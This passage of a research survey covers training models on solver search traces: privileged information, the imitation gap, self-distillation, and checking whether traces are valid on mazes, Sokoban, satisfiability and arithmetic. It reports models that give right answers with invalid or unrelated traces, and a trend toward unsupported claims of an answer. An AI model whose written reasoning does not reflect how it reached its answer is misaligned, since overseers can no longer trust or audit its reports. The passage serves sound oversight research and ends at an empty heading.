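A fully stated problem determines the right branch, so a learner with enough computation could find it, but training may not teach a model to do so. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, tested this on path-star graphs, in which several arms of equal length lead out from a central node. The problem lists every connection in random order and names the start and the goal, and the model has to write out the arm that ends at the goal.

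The researchers trained two transformers and Mamba, a network with a different design, on 200,000 examples until the models fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, accuracy was about 1/d for d arms, no better than guessing. When the researchers started a model on a randomly chosen arm, it almost always followed that arm correctly to the end, except on graphs with many arms, where training was difficult. As in the four-branch example, the trained models followed real connections to the wrong place.

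Their explanation starts from teacher forcing, which supplies the correct previous node during training, so the model can find the next one by looking up a single connection. The model learns this shortcut quickly, and from then on only the first node provides any training signal about how to find the goal. To predict that node, the model has to trace the whole arm back from the goal within one prediction. Getting all but one of these steps right still gives the wrong node, so the model cannot learn the full procedure gradually.

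The problem already contained the necessary information, and writing the path in reverse, from the goal to the start, removed the difficulty. In that order, each node has only one possible predecessor, and even models trained from scratch could learn the task.

Later work shows that the failure can be avoided even in the forward direction. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, found settings in which models trained with teacher forcing learn the task. His follow-up, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), traces the failure to a shortcut that absorbs the supervision and gives several ways for ordinary language models to solve the task. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports perfect accuracy on a graph with five arms after adding a training objective for predicting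 the order of later tokens. Whether information counts as hidden therefore depends on the training method as well as the trace.

### Four kinds of hidden information

Solver traces can hide internal state, tie-breaking rules, knowledge of the answer, or the formal version of the problem.

Internal state is whatever the solver keeps in memory but doesn't print. A reader can rebuild some of it, such as the open list of A*, by replaying the trace. But many logic solvers choose the next variable using scores that they update during the search. If the trace lists only the choices, a reader has to run the solver again to recover the scores. A model that imitates such a trace may make legal choices that the solver would not have made.

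Tie-breaking rules decide between options that the solver rates equally. A model can learn a rule that depends on something visible, such as taking the cell with the smaller x coordinate first, but it can't learn to predict a random choice.

Knowledge of the answer gets into a trace when a program solves the problem first and then prints a tidy trace, or when someone edits the trace afterwards. For example, Moon and colleagues repaired Countdown traces with steps from known solutions.

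When the solver works from formulas and the model gets only prose, the solver may use information the model lacks. For example, a seating puzzle may place Ann next to Bob without specifying whether the table is round. The formulas must specify the shape, so the solver's first step may rule out a seat for a reason that isn't in the prose. The model learns the usual reading and applies it even where it is wrong. All its steps can be legal under that reading, so an overseer has to check the translation from prose to formulas as well as the steps.

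These kinds of hidden information can have the same effect on the loss and very different effects on the trace. Take an open 2-by-2 grid with the start at (0,0) and the goal at (1,1). A* closes the start and creates (1,0) and (0,1), both with g = 1, h = 1 and f = 2. Suppose that among cells with equal f it prefers the one with the smaller h, and tosses a coin if those are equal too. The trace then continues in one of two ways:

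- `close 1 0 c1 c1`, `create 1 1 c2 c0`, `close 1 1 c2 c0`
- `close 0 1 c1 c1`, `create 1 1 c2 c0`, `close 1 1 c2 c0`

The model can do no better than give each trace a probability of 1/2, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. Both traces pass even a strict validator and both routes are as short as possible, so all of the model's traces are valid even though only half match the recorded one. In a maze with 100 such ties, the loss can't fall below 69 and an exact match is practically impossible, though every trace may still be correct. An overseer who uses the loss to estimate validity would have to subtract this minimum first.

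In a second maze, the two cells are the entrances to two long corridors, only one of which reaches the goal. The solver has already solved the maze, so it always enters the right one. If the model can't follow a corridor to its end within one prediction, it again gives each entrance a probability of 1/2 and has a loss of 0.69, but now half of its traces run into a dead end. No training trace shows the solver leaving a dead end, so the model has no example of what to write there. It may stop, or it may write a step through the wall, because every corridor in its training traces led to the goal. The loss is the same in both mazes, so only checking the traces would reveal that the model reaches dead ends in the second.

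### Evidence from teachers that see the solution

The closest measurements on large language models come from on-policy self-distillation, in which one copy of a model grades another with the help of a worked solution. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of the method in mathematics, describe the procedure:

1. The student receives a problem and writes an attempt of up to 1,024 tokens.
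2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, receives the problem and the worked solution. It writes nothing, but gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position in the student's attempt.
3. The loss is the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the student's, averaged over positions, with a cap on how much any one vocabulary item can contribute.
4. Training adjusts the student to lower this loss, and the cycle repeats with new problems.

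As in DAgger, the expert labels states that the learner reached itself. Robert and Qader report that, in the founding paper, this method raised the score of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 36.7% to 43.9% at its best checkpoint. They warn that an AIME contest has only thirty questions, so one question moves the score by more than three points.

Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, measured how much the teacher's advantage depends on the solution. They cut off the student's attempts at various points and let the model continue, with and without the solution. The table gives the share of continuations from Qwen3-1.7B that reached the correct answer.

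| Extra text given to the model | Attempts that had failed | Attempts that had succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Worked solution | 77% | 99% |
| Final answer only | 61% | 98% |
| Solution to another problem | 32% | 91% |
| None (the student) | 37% | 95% |

The teacher is far better than the student on failed attempts, where the student most needs help, and barely better on successful ones. This advantage comes from text that the student won't have.

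Hossain and colleagues also give the imitation gap an exact size. Let z be the problem and the text so far, R the hidden solution and A the next token, which the teacher draws from q(· | z, R). The student's distribution p(· | z) can't depend on R. The average KL divergence between them is smallest at

p\*(a | z) = E[ q(a | z, R) | z ]

and the loss that remains is I(A; R | Z = z), the conditional mutual information. This measures how much the teacher's next token reveals about the hidden solution to someone who already has z. The proof splits the loss into a part that the student can't change and the KL divergence from p\* to p, which is zero only when p equals p\*. In the four-branch example the teacher's token reveals exactly which of four equally likely branches is right, so the remaining loss is log 4. The student is also, on average, at least as uncertain as the teacher, because mixing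 confident predictions that disagree gives an unconfident one.

They add two qualifications. Each problem came with one fixed solution, so a capable enough student could in principle infer it. The training loss is also capped, so the proposition doesn't describe the actual procedure exactly.

The standard method raised the starting model's average score across three competitions by 3.05 points with 1.7 billion parameters, 1.98 with 4 billion and 0.14 with 8 billion. Hossain and colleagues then trained only on attempts that reached the right answer, and showed the teacher another of the student's attempts instead of the worked solution. With these changes, the gains were 3.64, 3.84 and 3.19 points. They sampled eight attempts per problem to find enough successful ones, which increased the number of generated tokens for the smallest model from 2.76 million to 43.5 million.

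This fits the theory, but it doesn't isolate the imitation gap. Over 60% of the ordinary attempts by the two smaller models hit the length limit without giving an answer, so the training text for the new method was also more often complete. Most scores came from a single training run, and Hossain and colleagues consider the difference between the two methods at 1.7 billion parameters inconclusive.

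A larger audit suggests that the solution may not be what helps. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) compared teachers that received the solution with teachers that received only the problem. They used Qwen3 models, which have a thinking mode that writes a long block of reasoning before the answer. When the teacher used this mode and the student did not, students of the problem-only teacher scored higher by 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points at the three model sizes, although the smallest difference could be chance. Qiu and Agarwal conclude that the largest gains come from the teacher's thinking mode.

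The solution did make the teacher much better at solving problems. On problems that the 4-billion-parameter model had failed twelve times out of twelve, accuracy on new attempts rose from 1% to 64%. After a confirmed error in the student's text, the teacher reached a valid solution in 74.5% to 88.5% of continuations, depending on model size, compared with 48.5% to 66% when it was not given the solution. But when Qiu and Agarwal asked it whether a text was correct so far, it flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the texts that contained an error. The teacher could finish the problem without identifying the error, so it is a poor guide to whether individual steps are correct.

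The solution can also help the student. When teacher and student both used thinking mode, a teacher without the solution would have started out identical to the student and taught it nothing. The standard method with the solution lowered scores by 1.9 to 3.6 points after 100 updates, but a variant that discounts the signal that comes only from the solution raised them by 0.7 to 1.9 points.

Giving the teacher the solution also added little in other controlled comparisons. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) gave teachers six versions of the reference for each of 5,319 problems, from the bare answer to a full reasoning trace. Qwen3-1.7B showed much of the improvement even with no reference. A polished solution added 1.3 points, but this gain was not statistically significant after correcting for the six versions tested.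 For a second model, SmolLM3-3B, the full trace added 2 points halfway through training.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, found that training a student to match the teacher more closely, with no cap on the loss, hurt performance. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 14.8% to about 9.4%, and its responses shrank from 3,900 to 2,500 tokens. When they trained students to move away from the teacher, accuracy rose steeply and responses became much longer, even if the teacher's solution was for a different problem. Students that copy the teacher explore less because a teacher that already has the answer has little need to explore.

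For auditing, changes in the written text matter more than the scores. *DAPD* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts responses that assert an answer without support and then argue as if it were known. Across five model sizes, these rose during training from 13 to 37 per 10,000, while average accuracy fell from 59.6% to 53.2%. When Wu and colleagues kept the same teacher but let the student side also see a complete solution during training, such claims were 45% less frequent late in training, and accuracy was 6.2 points higher. Even at their peak, the claims appeared in fewer than 0.4% of responses, so they can't by themselves explain most of the lost accuracy.

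*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that words such as "hint" and "secret" became more common in text the model wrote with privileged information, but not meaningfully more common in text it wrote without that information. This is reassuring, but a keyword search would miss an unsupported claim that uses none of those words.

All of these teachers are language models grading free-form mathematics, so their results are only indirect evidence about solver traces. A solver has no thinking mode or stylistic habits to pass on, and its steps are fixed before the student writes anything. The averaging result applies to any teacher, but the sizes of the gains and losses do not carry over to solvers. *DOPD* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a gap in capability, which training can close, from a gap in information, which it can't. A teacher that is a frozen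 copy of the student initially differs from it only in information, whereas a solver usually differs in both.

### Remedies and their costs

Robert and Qader take from robotics the rule that privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it perceives. In one driving project, one system learned from an exact map of the scene, and a second system learned to imitate the first using only a camera. This worked because the camera image contained the information the first system had got from the map. For solver traces, the rule means that each step should follow from the problem and the text so far, by a computation small enough for the model to carry out.

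**Printing the state** puts the solver's memory into the text. The shortest-path traces in *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) do this by giving a path's cumulative cost at every step, so later steps can reuse the partial results. But printing the state makes traces longer. Suppose an A* run creates 320 cells and closes 300, at five tokens a line, for 3,100 tokens in all. If the open list holds 20 cells on average, printing each cell's coordinates and f before every `close` line adds 300 × 20 × 3 = 18,000 tokens, which makes the trace almost seven times as long. Printing only the cells with the smallest f adds fewer tokens, but the model then has to find them in a single step. The validator also has more to check, since the model can copy the list wrongly.

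Breaking ties in a fixed order instead of at random can be enough to make each step a function of visible text. This removes the irreducible loss from ties, but the model then trains on only one of several good ways to search. If a solver relies on internal scores, someone has to rewrite it to use simpler rules, which may make it slower. For problems in prose, the trace can start with the formal statement, but an overseer then has to judge whether the translation is right, because a validator can't. Reversing the path worked for path-star graphs because each node has only one predecessor. In an ordinary maze, a cell can have several, so working backwards from the goal also requires search.

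Recording the search means printing the failed branches as well as the successful one. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) uses a puzzle about two doors to show what is lost when they are left out. Behind one door is gold, with a reward of 10, and behind the other is a tiger, with a penalty of 100. Listening at the doors carries a penalty of 1. An expert who knows where the tiger is never listens. Ignoring the discount for delay, a learner that copies the expert opens a door at random and averages −45, while one that listens first gets 9 if its hearing is perfect. Similarly, a solver that already has the answer never demonstrates how to explore a branch, find that it fails and go back.

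If the solver in the four-branch example instead tries the branches in a fixed order and prints each attempt, the model no longer has to guess which branch is right. It starts with the first branch, reads in its own text that the branch failed, and moves to the next. The trace also gives an overseer evidence that the rejected branches fail. On average the solver has to explore 2.5 branches, so the trace grows from 10 steps to 25, plus the lines for going back. With five layers of four-way choices there are 1,024 possible endpoints, and a search in fixed order visits about 512 of them on average. A good heuristic shortens the search, but the model must then be able to compute it.

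**Mixing in reward-based training** lets the learner find its own behaviour where it can't copy the teacher's. The method of Weihs and colleagues, ADVISOR, uses the loss

E[ w(S) · (imitation loss) + (1 − w(S)) · (reward loss) ]

ADVISOR sets the weight w by training an auxiliary model to predict the teacher's action from what the learner can see. The weight is near 1 when the prediction is close to the teacher's action, so the learner imitates, and near 0 when it isn't, so the learner relies on reward. With four branches, w would drop at the first step and stay high for the other nine. A reward can't show which branch is right, but it can favour a model that examines the branches before choosing one. Weihs and colleagues tested ADVISOR on games and simulated navigation, where it did better than imitation alone, reward alone and fixed combinations of the two.

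Training with rewards takes far more sampling than self-distillation. In the comparison that Robert and Qader describe, a standard reinforcement-learning method generated eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens per problem, while self-distillation generated one of 1,024 tokens. The order of training also matters. In the four-door example, a learner that has first imitated the teacher no longer tries the coded door, so a reward could favour that door only after the learner had hit on the whole code by chance. As with R1-Zero, rewarding correct answers does not keep the steps legal either.

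## Experiments on accuracy: what small models gain from search traces

In 2024, several groups trained small transformers from scratch on solver traces. They wanted models that solved more puzzles, so most scored the answers without checking the steps. Some of the scores are still relevant to auditing, because the model had to copy the solver token for token to earn them.

### Search traces against bare solutions

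Lehnert and colleagues trained two kinds of model on the same problems. Search-augmented models wrote the A* trace and then the plan, while solution-only models wrote just the plan. The networks had between 15 million and about 750 million parameters and were trained only on puzzles in the A* notation. Walls filled 30% to 50% of each maze, and the researchers kept only mazes whose shortest route was at least as long as the maze was wide.

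Training on search traces made the task much easier to learn. With 100,000 training mazes or fewer, the smallest model trained on traces outperformed models more than ten times its size that were trained only on solutions, although it wrote about ten times as many tokens. The solution-only models also lost accuracy much faster as the mazes grew.

In the data where A* broke ties in a fixed order, an output counted as correct only if it matched A*'s trace and plan exactly. Search-augmented models passed this test on more than 90% of new mazes, with traces thousands of tokens long, and Lehnert and colleagues saw no sign of compounding errors. Because a trace that matches A*'s exactly is valid, at least this share of all the models' traces would pass even a strict validator.

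Accuracy falls as the mazes get larger. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (Nolte, 2024) lists the scores of the 175-million-parameter model after training on 100,000 mazes: 98.5% for 10-by-10 mazes, 90.4% for 20-by-20 and 70.2% for 30-by-30. Longer traces explain only part of this fall. In *Dualformer* (Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2025), a similar model wrote an average of 851 tokens for 20-by-20 mazes and 1,538 for 30-by-30. If the traces here had similar lengths, a constant error rate per token would have lowered the score from 90.4% to only about 83%. The individual steps must also have become harder to predict, perhaps because the model has to find the smallest f in a longer open list.

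When A* broke ties at random, Lehnert and colleagues scored the models differently. They sampled 64 outputs for each problem and counted the problem as solved if any of the 64 plans was optimal. These scores don't measure whether the traces were valid.

All their Sokoban results use this rule. In Sokoban, a worker pushes boxes onto marked docks and can't pull them, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The table gives the share of 200 new puzzles for which a model found an optimal plan.

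| Model | Parameters | Solved optimally |
|---|---|---|
| Solution-only | 45 million | 86.8% |
| Search-augmented | 45 million | 90.8% |
| Searchformer (three rounds of further training) | 45 million | 93.7% |
| Solution-only | 175 million | 90.0% |
| Search-augmented | 175 million | 93.2% |
| Solution-only | 757 million | 92.2% |

Training on traces improved accuracy at both model sizes where the comparison is possible, but the margins are small. Each puzzle counts for half a percentage point, so Searchformer's lead over the largest solution-only model is three puzzles.

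Comparisons with solution-only models can't show whether the failed branches in a trace are useful, because those models write no intermediate steps. *Stream of Search* (Gandhi et al., 2024) tested this with the number game Countdown. One model was trained on the searches of simple heuristic solvers, including the dead ends, and another on only the steps of an optimal solution. The search-trained model solved about 51% of new problems, even though many of the searches in its training data never reached the target. The other model solved about 26%. This fits the earlier analysis of privileged information, since an optimal path comes from a solver that already has the answer.

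### Shorter searches prove less

Searchformer started as the 45-million-parameter search-augmented model. For each training puzzle, Lehnert and colleagues sampled 32 outputs and took the shortest one that ended in an optimal plan. This output replaced the original training sequence if it was shorter. They trained the model on the new data for 10,000 steps and repeated the process twice. On puzzles that the final model solved optimally, its traces were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A*.

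A* has limited room for such savings. In Sokoban, the estimate h is the sum of each box's Manhattan distance to the nearest dock. One push changes that sum by at most one, so h is consistent. A* must therefore close every reachable state whose f is below the cost of the best plan, since any of them might lead to a cheaper one. The order in which it breaks ties affects only how many states it closes among those whose f equals that cost.

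A short trace can therefore have two explanations. The model may have learned to break ties well, in which case the trace still proves that the plan is optimal, or it may have skipped states that A* has to examine, in which case the trace doesn't prove it. Lehnert and colleagues report plan quality and trace length, which can't distinguish the two. Su and colleagues describe Searchformer's traces as sketches of the search.

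Su and colleagues extended the idea by deleting parts of the training traces. Their model, Dualformer, trains on a random mixture of complete traces and traces with one of four levels of deletion. The small walled grid used earlier shows what each level removes.

| Level | What the trace loses | What remains in the small grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every `close` line | `create 0 0 c0 c2`, `create 0 1 c1 c3`, `create 1 1 c2 c2`, `create 2 1 c3 c1`, `create 2 0 c4 c0` |
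| 2 | The costs as well | `create 0 0`, `create 0 1`, `create 1 1`, `create 2 1`, `create 2 0` |
| 3 | Also 30% of the `create` lines, at random | For example, `create 0 0`, `create 1 1`, `create 2 1`, `create 2 0` |
| 4 | The whole trace | Nothing |

The 15-million-parameter Dualformer found an optimal plan for 97.6% of 30-by-30 mazes, with traces averaging 854 tokens. A model of the same size trained only on complete traces found one for 93.3%, with traces averaging 1,538 tokens. In Sokoban, Dualformer scored 94.5% with an average of 1,482 tokens, while training only on complete traces gave 92.9% with 3,600. Su and colleagues used the same 64-attempt rule and scored only the plans, not the traces.

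Each level makes checking harder. At level 1, a validator given A*'s tie-breaking rule could work out the missing `close` lines from the costs. Level 2 removes the costs that determine the order of closing. In the level 3 example, (1,1) appears before any of its neighbours, so a validator can't determine whether a line is missing or the model made an illegal jump.

The mildest deletion gave almost all of the accuracy. A variant trained half on complete traces and half on traces without `close` lines reached 97.5% on 30-by-30 mazes, with 1,183 tokens. A developer who wanted both accuracy and checkable steps could use this variant. But Su and colleagues also wanted short outputs. If the score ignores the trace, training doesn't reward keeping anything that the plan doesn't need, including the evidence that no shorter route exists.

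Dualformer can also skip the trace on request. When it did, it still found an optimal plan for 80.0% of the 30-by-30 mazes, compared with 30.0% for a model trained only on solutions. Dualformer therefore kept much of the benefit of training on traces even without writing one, which makes it less safe to assume that a plan depends on the trace written before it.

### Efficient traces can be harder to learn

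Solvers that take more steps sometimes produce better traces for training. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) compares ways of finding the path with the lowest total weight through a layered graph, where every connection leads from one layer to the next. The graphs had up to seven layers after the starting node and up to six nodes in a layer, and each connection had a whole-number weight from 1 to 5. Each step of a trace states a partial path and its total weight.

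Dynamic programming finds the shortest path to every node in one layer before moving to the next. Depth-first search follows a path to its end, then goes back to an earlier node, and it redoes part of its work whenever it finds a shorter path to a node it has already visited. The average trace had 33 steps with dynamic programming and 58 with depth-first search. Both kinds of trace contain only correct statements and enough information to build an optimal path.

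The researchers trained models with 28.5 million parameters on equal numbers of tokens from each solver. The depth-first model answered more accurately, although its traces were longer and it therefore trained on about a third fewer graphs. When both models trained on about 200,000 graphs instead, the gap grew, and only the depth-first model was reliable on new graphs.

Extra tokens alone don't explain the difference. When the researchers repeated every dynamic-programming step, the traces averaged 65 steps and accuracy fell slightly. They attribute the depth-first model's advantage to predictability. The model assigned higher probabilities to its next tokens, probably because a depth-first step usually extends the path from the previous step.

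When a solver orders its steps at random, the model can't fully predict the order, which adds to its loss. Suppose a layer has three nodes with three outgoing connections each. The dynamic-programming solver takes the layer's nine connections in random order, so there are 9! = 362,880 possible orders, and the model's minimum loss on this choice is log 9!, or about 12.8. Depth-first search handles all three connections from one node before moving to the next. That leaves 3! orders for each node and a minimum loss of 3 log 3!, or about 5.4, if no path needs revising. A fixed order would remove this part of the loss for both solvers and might narrow the gap between them, but none of the trace types in the comparison used one.

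Randomness in the training traces also caused trouble when the models wrote their own. In one version of the dynamic-programming data, the solver ignored a completed step half the time and had to repeat it later. When a model trained on these traces always chose the most probable token, it found the optimal path in only 18% of cases and averaged 231 steps because it kept getting stuck in loops. When it sampled from its full distribution, it found the optimal path in 81% of cases and averaged 74 steps.

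For the main comparison, the researchers parsed the written steps and found that when a model answered correctly, its trace was usually perfect. In the depth-first runs, the loss often dropped suddenly early in the second pass through the data. During one such drop, the share of steps whose stated cost matched the path rose from 33% to 97%.

For auditable traces, these results favour a solver that writes each line so that it follows closely from the text just before it. The extra length adds little work for a validator, which can check a depth-first step in this task by looking up one connection and adding its cost to an earlier total. However, the evidence comes from one artificial task and one small type of network, and the researchers expect that different traces might work better for sorting or theorem proving.

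### Accuracy without traces

A different training objective can raise accuracy without any trace. Nolte trained an 8-million-parameter model on the mazes and plans from the fixed-order A* data. The model had to fill in tokens hidden at random positions in the plan, instead of always predicting the next token. The share of hidden tokens varied from almost none to almost all, so the model learned to predict steps far ahead and to work backwards from later ones. After training, it wrote plans in the usual left-to-right order.

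One model reproduced the recorded plan for 85.5% of 30-by-30 mazes. Lehnert and colleagues' 175-million-parameter models scored 19.3% when trained without traces and 70.2% when trained with them.

The last comparison doesn't establish that the trace-trained model finds worse plans. The 70.2% counts only outputs in which the whole trace was also correct, so a perfect plan that followed one wrong trace token counted as a failure. The published settings also imply that the trace-trained model made about 64 training passes through 100,000 mazes, while Nolte allowed up to 3,000 passes.

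These results suggest that next-token training on bare plans was a weak baseline, and that traces are only one way to improve on it. Bachmann and Nagarajan had attributed a similar failure on path-star graphs to teacher forcing. The alternatives to traces matter for oversight because a developer who cares only about correct plans may have no reason to keep the traces.

### Scoring answers and traces separately

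In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) evaluated both answers and traces on satisfiability problems. Each problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies every clause.

The traces follow DPLL, a standard procedure that sets one variable to a trial value, deduces every value that this forces, and backtracks when a clause becomes false. Take the clauses "not a or b" and "not a or not b". If DPLL first sets a to true, the first clause forces b to be true. The second clause is then false, so DPLL backtracks and sets a to false.

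Validators are especially useful for this problem because the one-word answer "unsatisfiable" needs a complete and correct trace to prove it, while anyone can check a satisfying assignment directly.

Pan and colleagues trained models with 70 million and 160 million parameters on sets of 500,000 formulas with either 6 to 10 or 11 to 15 variables. One of their three test sets consisted of pairs of formulas, one satisfiable and one not, that differ in a single token. A model can't tell the two apart by counting how often variables appear.

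A trace counted as correct only if every token was a move that DPLL allows. The model could choose variables in any order, so a correct trace didn't have to match the recorded one. Trace validity here is the share of all outputs that pass this strict check.

Answer accuracy was between 99.1% and 100% for every combination of training and test sets within the trained range of sizes. Trace validity ranged from 86.1% to 99.4% and was lowest when the training formulas favoured some variables and values over others and the test formulas came from the matched pairs. In that case, the models for formulas with 11 to 15 variables gave the right answer 99.8% of the time, so at least 13.7% of their outputs combined a right answer with an invalid trace.

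The errors probably come from the difficulty of learning DPLL from data, not from a limit on what a transformer can express. Pan and colleagues built a seven-layer transformer that carries out DPLL, setting its weights by hand. A version for up to 20 variables answered every test formula correctly. The trained networks used a somewhat different design, so the comparison is not exact.

### Larger problems and longer inputs

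Pan and colleagues report that their trained models' accuracy fell drastically on formulas with more variables than those seen in training. Their hand-built network gives one reason to expect this, because its parameter count grows with the square of the number of variables. Small errors in attention also stop fixed weights from handling ever larger formulas.

Dualformer did not learn a version of A* that works on any grid. Su and colleagues trained it on 20-by-20 mazes with walls in 30% to 50% of the cells, then tested it on other densities. It solved 72% of the mazes with walls in 60% of the cells, but none of those with walls in 10% or 20%, even though these looked easier. It may have failed on them because their descriptions were shorter than any in training.

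In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) studied why transformers struggle to search, using small models that had to name the next node on a path to a goal. They designed the training graphs so that shortcuts wouldn't work, and generated as many as the models needed. Without intermediate steps, a six-layer model trained on searches of up to 12 steps was right 99% of the time on searches of 13 steps, 84% at 15 and 49% at 20. The researchers analysed the network and found that each layer merges sets of nodes that can be reached from one another. The reach can at most double with each layer, so the network's depth limits how far it can search.

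Depth-first traces avoid this limit because the model has to find only the next node at each step. Saparov and colleagues gave a three-layer model the graph and a correct trace up to some point, and asked for the next node. The model could learn this for every graph size they tried, but training became harder as the graphs grew. Bigger models needed fewer examples but more computation in total. The researchers conclude that scale doesn't solve the problem, but they allow that much larger models might behave differently. The largest model in their main scaling test had only 60 million parameters.

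Training on more detailed steps has produced better results on long inputs. Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained language model with 7 billion parameters, on traces modelled on a Turing machine. This is an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time according to a fixed table of rules. Python programs for 18 tasks printed the traces, which have three features:

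- The steps run in one sequence, with every pass through a loop written out.
- Each step performs one simple operation.
- Each step begins by copying the values it needs from earlier in the text.

A step in adding 47 and 85, for instance, might read "digits 7 and 5, carry 0; write 2, carry 1". The step includes a copy of every value the operation needs, so the model doesn't have to search the text and calculate at the same time. A validator can check the arithmetic from that line alone and then confirm that the line copied the right digits.

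Hua and colleagues trained each model on 100,000 short inputs for a task, then tested it on medium and long inputs, which in their main comparison were 5 to 10 times longer than those in training. For addition, including decimals, accuracy was 97.0% on short inputs, 92.5% on medium and 86.5% on long. Two earlier trace formats reached 24.0% and 35.0% on the long inputs. The table gives answer accuracy for one task from each of eight types.

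| Type of algorithm | Medium inputs | Long inputs | Long inputs, no copied values | Long inputs, before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 94.2% | 90.0% | 88.0% | 38.6% |
| Enumeration | 96.0% | 92.6% | 63.6% | 36.8% |
| Iteration | 90.0% | 84.4% | 67.6% | 17.0% |
| Divide and conquer | 98.6% | 89.2% | 88.2% | 13.6% |
| Recursion | 99.6% | 87.0% | 84.8% | 3.0% |
| Dynamic programming | 90.2% | 71.8% | 74.8% | 13.0% |
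| Greedy choice | 91.8% | 62.0% | 30.8% | 3.4% |
| Backtracking | 83.6% | 76.0% | 69.2% | 4.0% |

Copying values made a large difference for enumeration, iteration and greedy choice, but little difference for simulation, recursion and divide and conquer. For dynamic programming, the model did slightly better on long inputs without copying. Hua and colleagues describe all three features as essential, which is too strong for dynamic programming.

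Models reached similar accuracy whether the traces were bare program output or a version in ordinary sentences. Models trained on an equal number of correct traces from DeepSeek-R1 were less accurate and generalised less well to long inputs. For most tasks where accuracy on long inputs was still limited, replacing a fifth of the short training examples with medium and long ones raised it quickly. Training on one task did little to improve accuracy on other tasks, even those that use the same type of algorithm.

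Hua and colleagues scored only the final answers, using another language model as the judge. A program could easily check their traces, and the satisfiability results show why the accuracy figures can't replace that check.

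## Experiments that check every step: mazes and synthetic arithmetic

Two studies, one on mazes and the other on arithmetic word problems, replayed every trace their models wrote. In both, the researchers trained a model on correct traces only and counted how often a right answer came with a valid trace. They then damaged the training traces to find out which features of the traces mattered. Vardhan Palod and Subbarao Kambhampati worked on both studies, but the results differ on whether a training trace has to belong to the problem it accompanies.

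### Validity on mazes

Valmeekam and colleagues used the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small general-purpose language model, without its learned parameters. They reduced the vocabulary to the maze notation, which left about 380 million parameters. For the 2026 version of their study, they trained this network on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells, each with its A* trace and plan.

They tested the models on five types of maze. In Wilson, Kruskal and DFS mazes, named after the algorithms that generate them, exactly one route connects any two cells without doubling back. Drunkard's-walk mazes come from a random walk that clears cells, leaving open areas with many possible routes. Searchformer-style mazes have walls scattered at random, like those of Lehnert and colleagues.

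A model trained on Wilson mazes solved 79.9% of new Wilson mazes, and 97.7% of its correct answers came with a valid search trace. This means about 78% of all its outputs had both a correct answer and a valid trace.

As the problems became longer, accuracy fell from 67.8% to 16.2%, and the share of right answers that a validator would accept fell from 87.9% to 51.8%.

A change in the type of maze had a similar effect. In the 2025 version of the study, a model trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes solved 30.8% of DFS mazes, with validity of 82.1% among the right answers. It solved only 25 of 1,000 drunkard's-walk mazes, and only one of those 25 answers had a valid trace. (The 2025 validator also rejected traces that closed a cell while another on the open list had a lower f. The 2026 list of errors omits this check, so validity figures from the two versions aren't strictly comparable.)

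The table shows how often each type of error came first in the 2026 Wilson model's traces, as a share of all its outputs on the five types of maze.

| First error | Share of outputs |
|---|---|
| None | 42.6% |
| Parsing error | 35.8% |
| Closing a cell that is not on the open list | 10.2% |
| Plan that differs from the trace | 8.2% |
| Entering a wall | 3.0% |
| All others | 0.2% |

Parsing errors may be so common because many traces never finish. Valmeekam and colleagues report that the model often reached its 32,000-token limit without producing a valid solution, and a trace cut off mid-line doesn't parse.

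They also compared the lengths of the model's traces with those of A* on the same mazes. The rank correlation was 0.98 on new Wilson mazes but 0.02 on Searchformer-style mazes. An overseer could therefore use trace length to judge a problem's difficulty on familiar types of maze, but not on unfamiliar ones.

Other networks show the same mismatch between answers and traces. Valmeekam and colleagues replayed outputs from the maze models that Lehnert and colleagues trained, and they found a significant number of correct plans with invalid traces at every model size from 15 million to 175 million parameters.

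### Training on traces from the wrong maze

To test whether the content of a trace matters, Valmeekam and colleagues trained models on swapped traces. Each training example keeps its own maze and correct plan, but the trace between them comes from running A* on a different maze, with a different start, goal and walls. The trace has the right form but contains no information about the problem.

The table compares two models from the 2026 version, each trained on 500,000 Searchformer-style mazes.

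| Test mazes | Accuracy, correct traces | Validity among right answers | Accuracy, swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searchformer-style | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% |
| Drunkard's walk | 62.1% | 85.2% | 95.4% |
| Wilson | 40.8% | 89.0% | 45.8% |
| Kruskal | 44.6% | 93.0% | 51.0% |
| DFS | 19.9% | 85.4% | 29.0% |

The model trained on swapped traces did better on every type of maze, and none of its traces was valid. In 61% of its outputs, the first error was closing a cell that was not on the open list, usually because the trace began at the start of a different maze. In another 34%, the trace entered a wall.

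Errors in writing the trace may explain much of the gap. The model trained on correct traces has to track the maze through thousands of tokens, and 31% of its outputs over the five test sets had a parsing error, compared with 4% for the swapped model. The swapped model's training traces were unrelated to the mazes they were paired with, so using the maze would not have helped it predict the trace. An unfamiliar maze therefore can't cause errors in its trace, which could also be why the swapped model did well on new types of maze.

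### How stable is the result?

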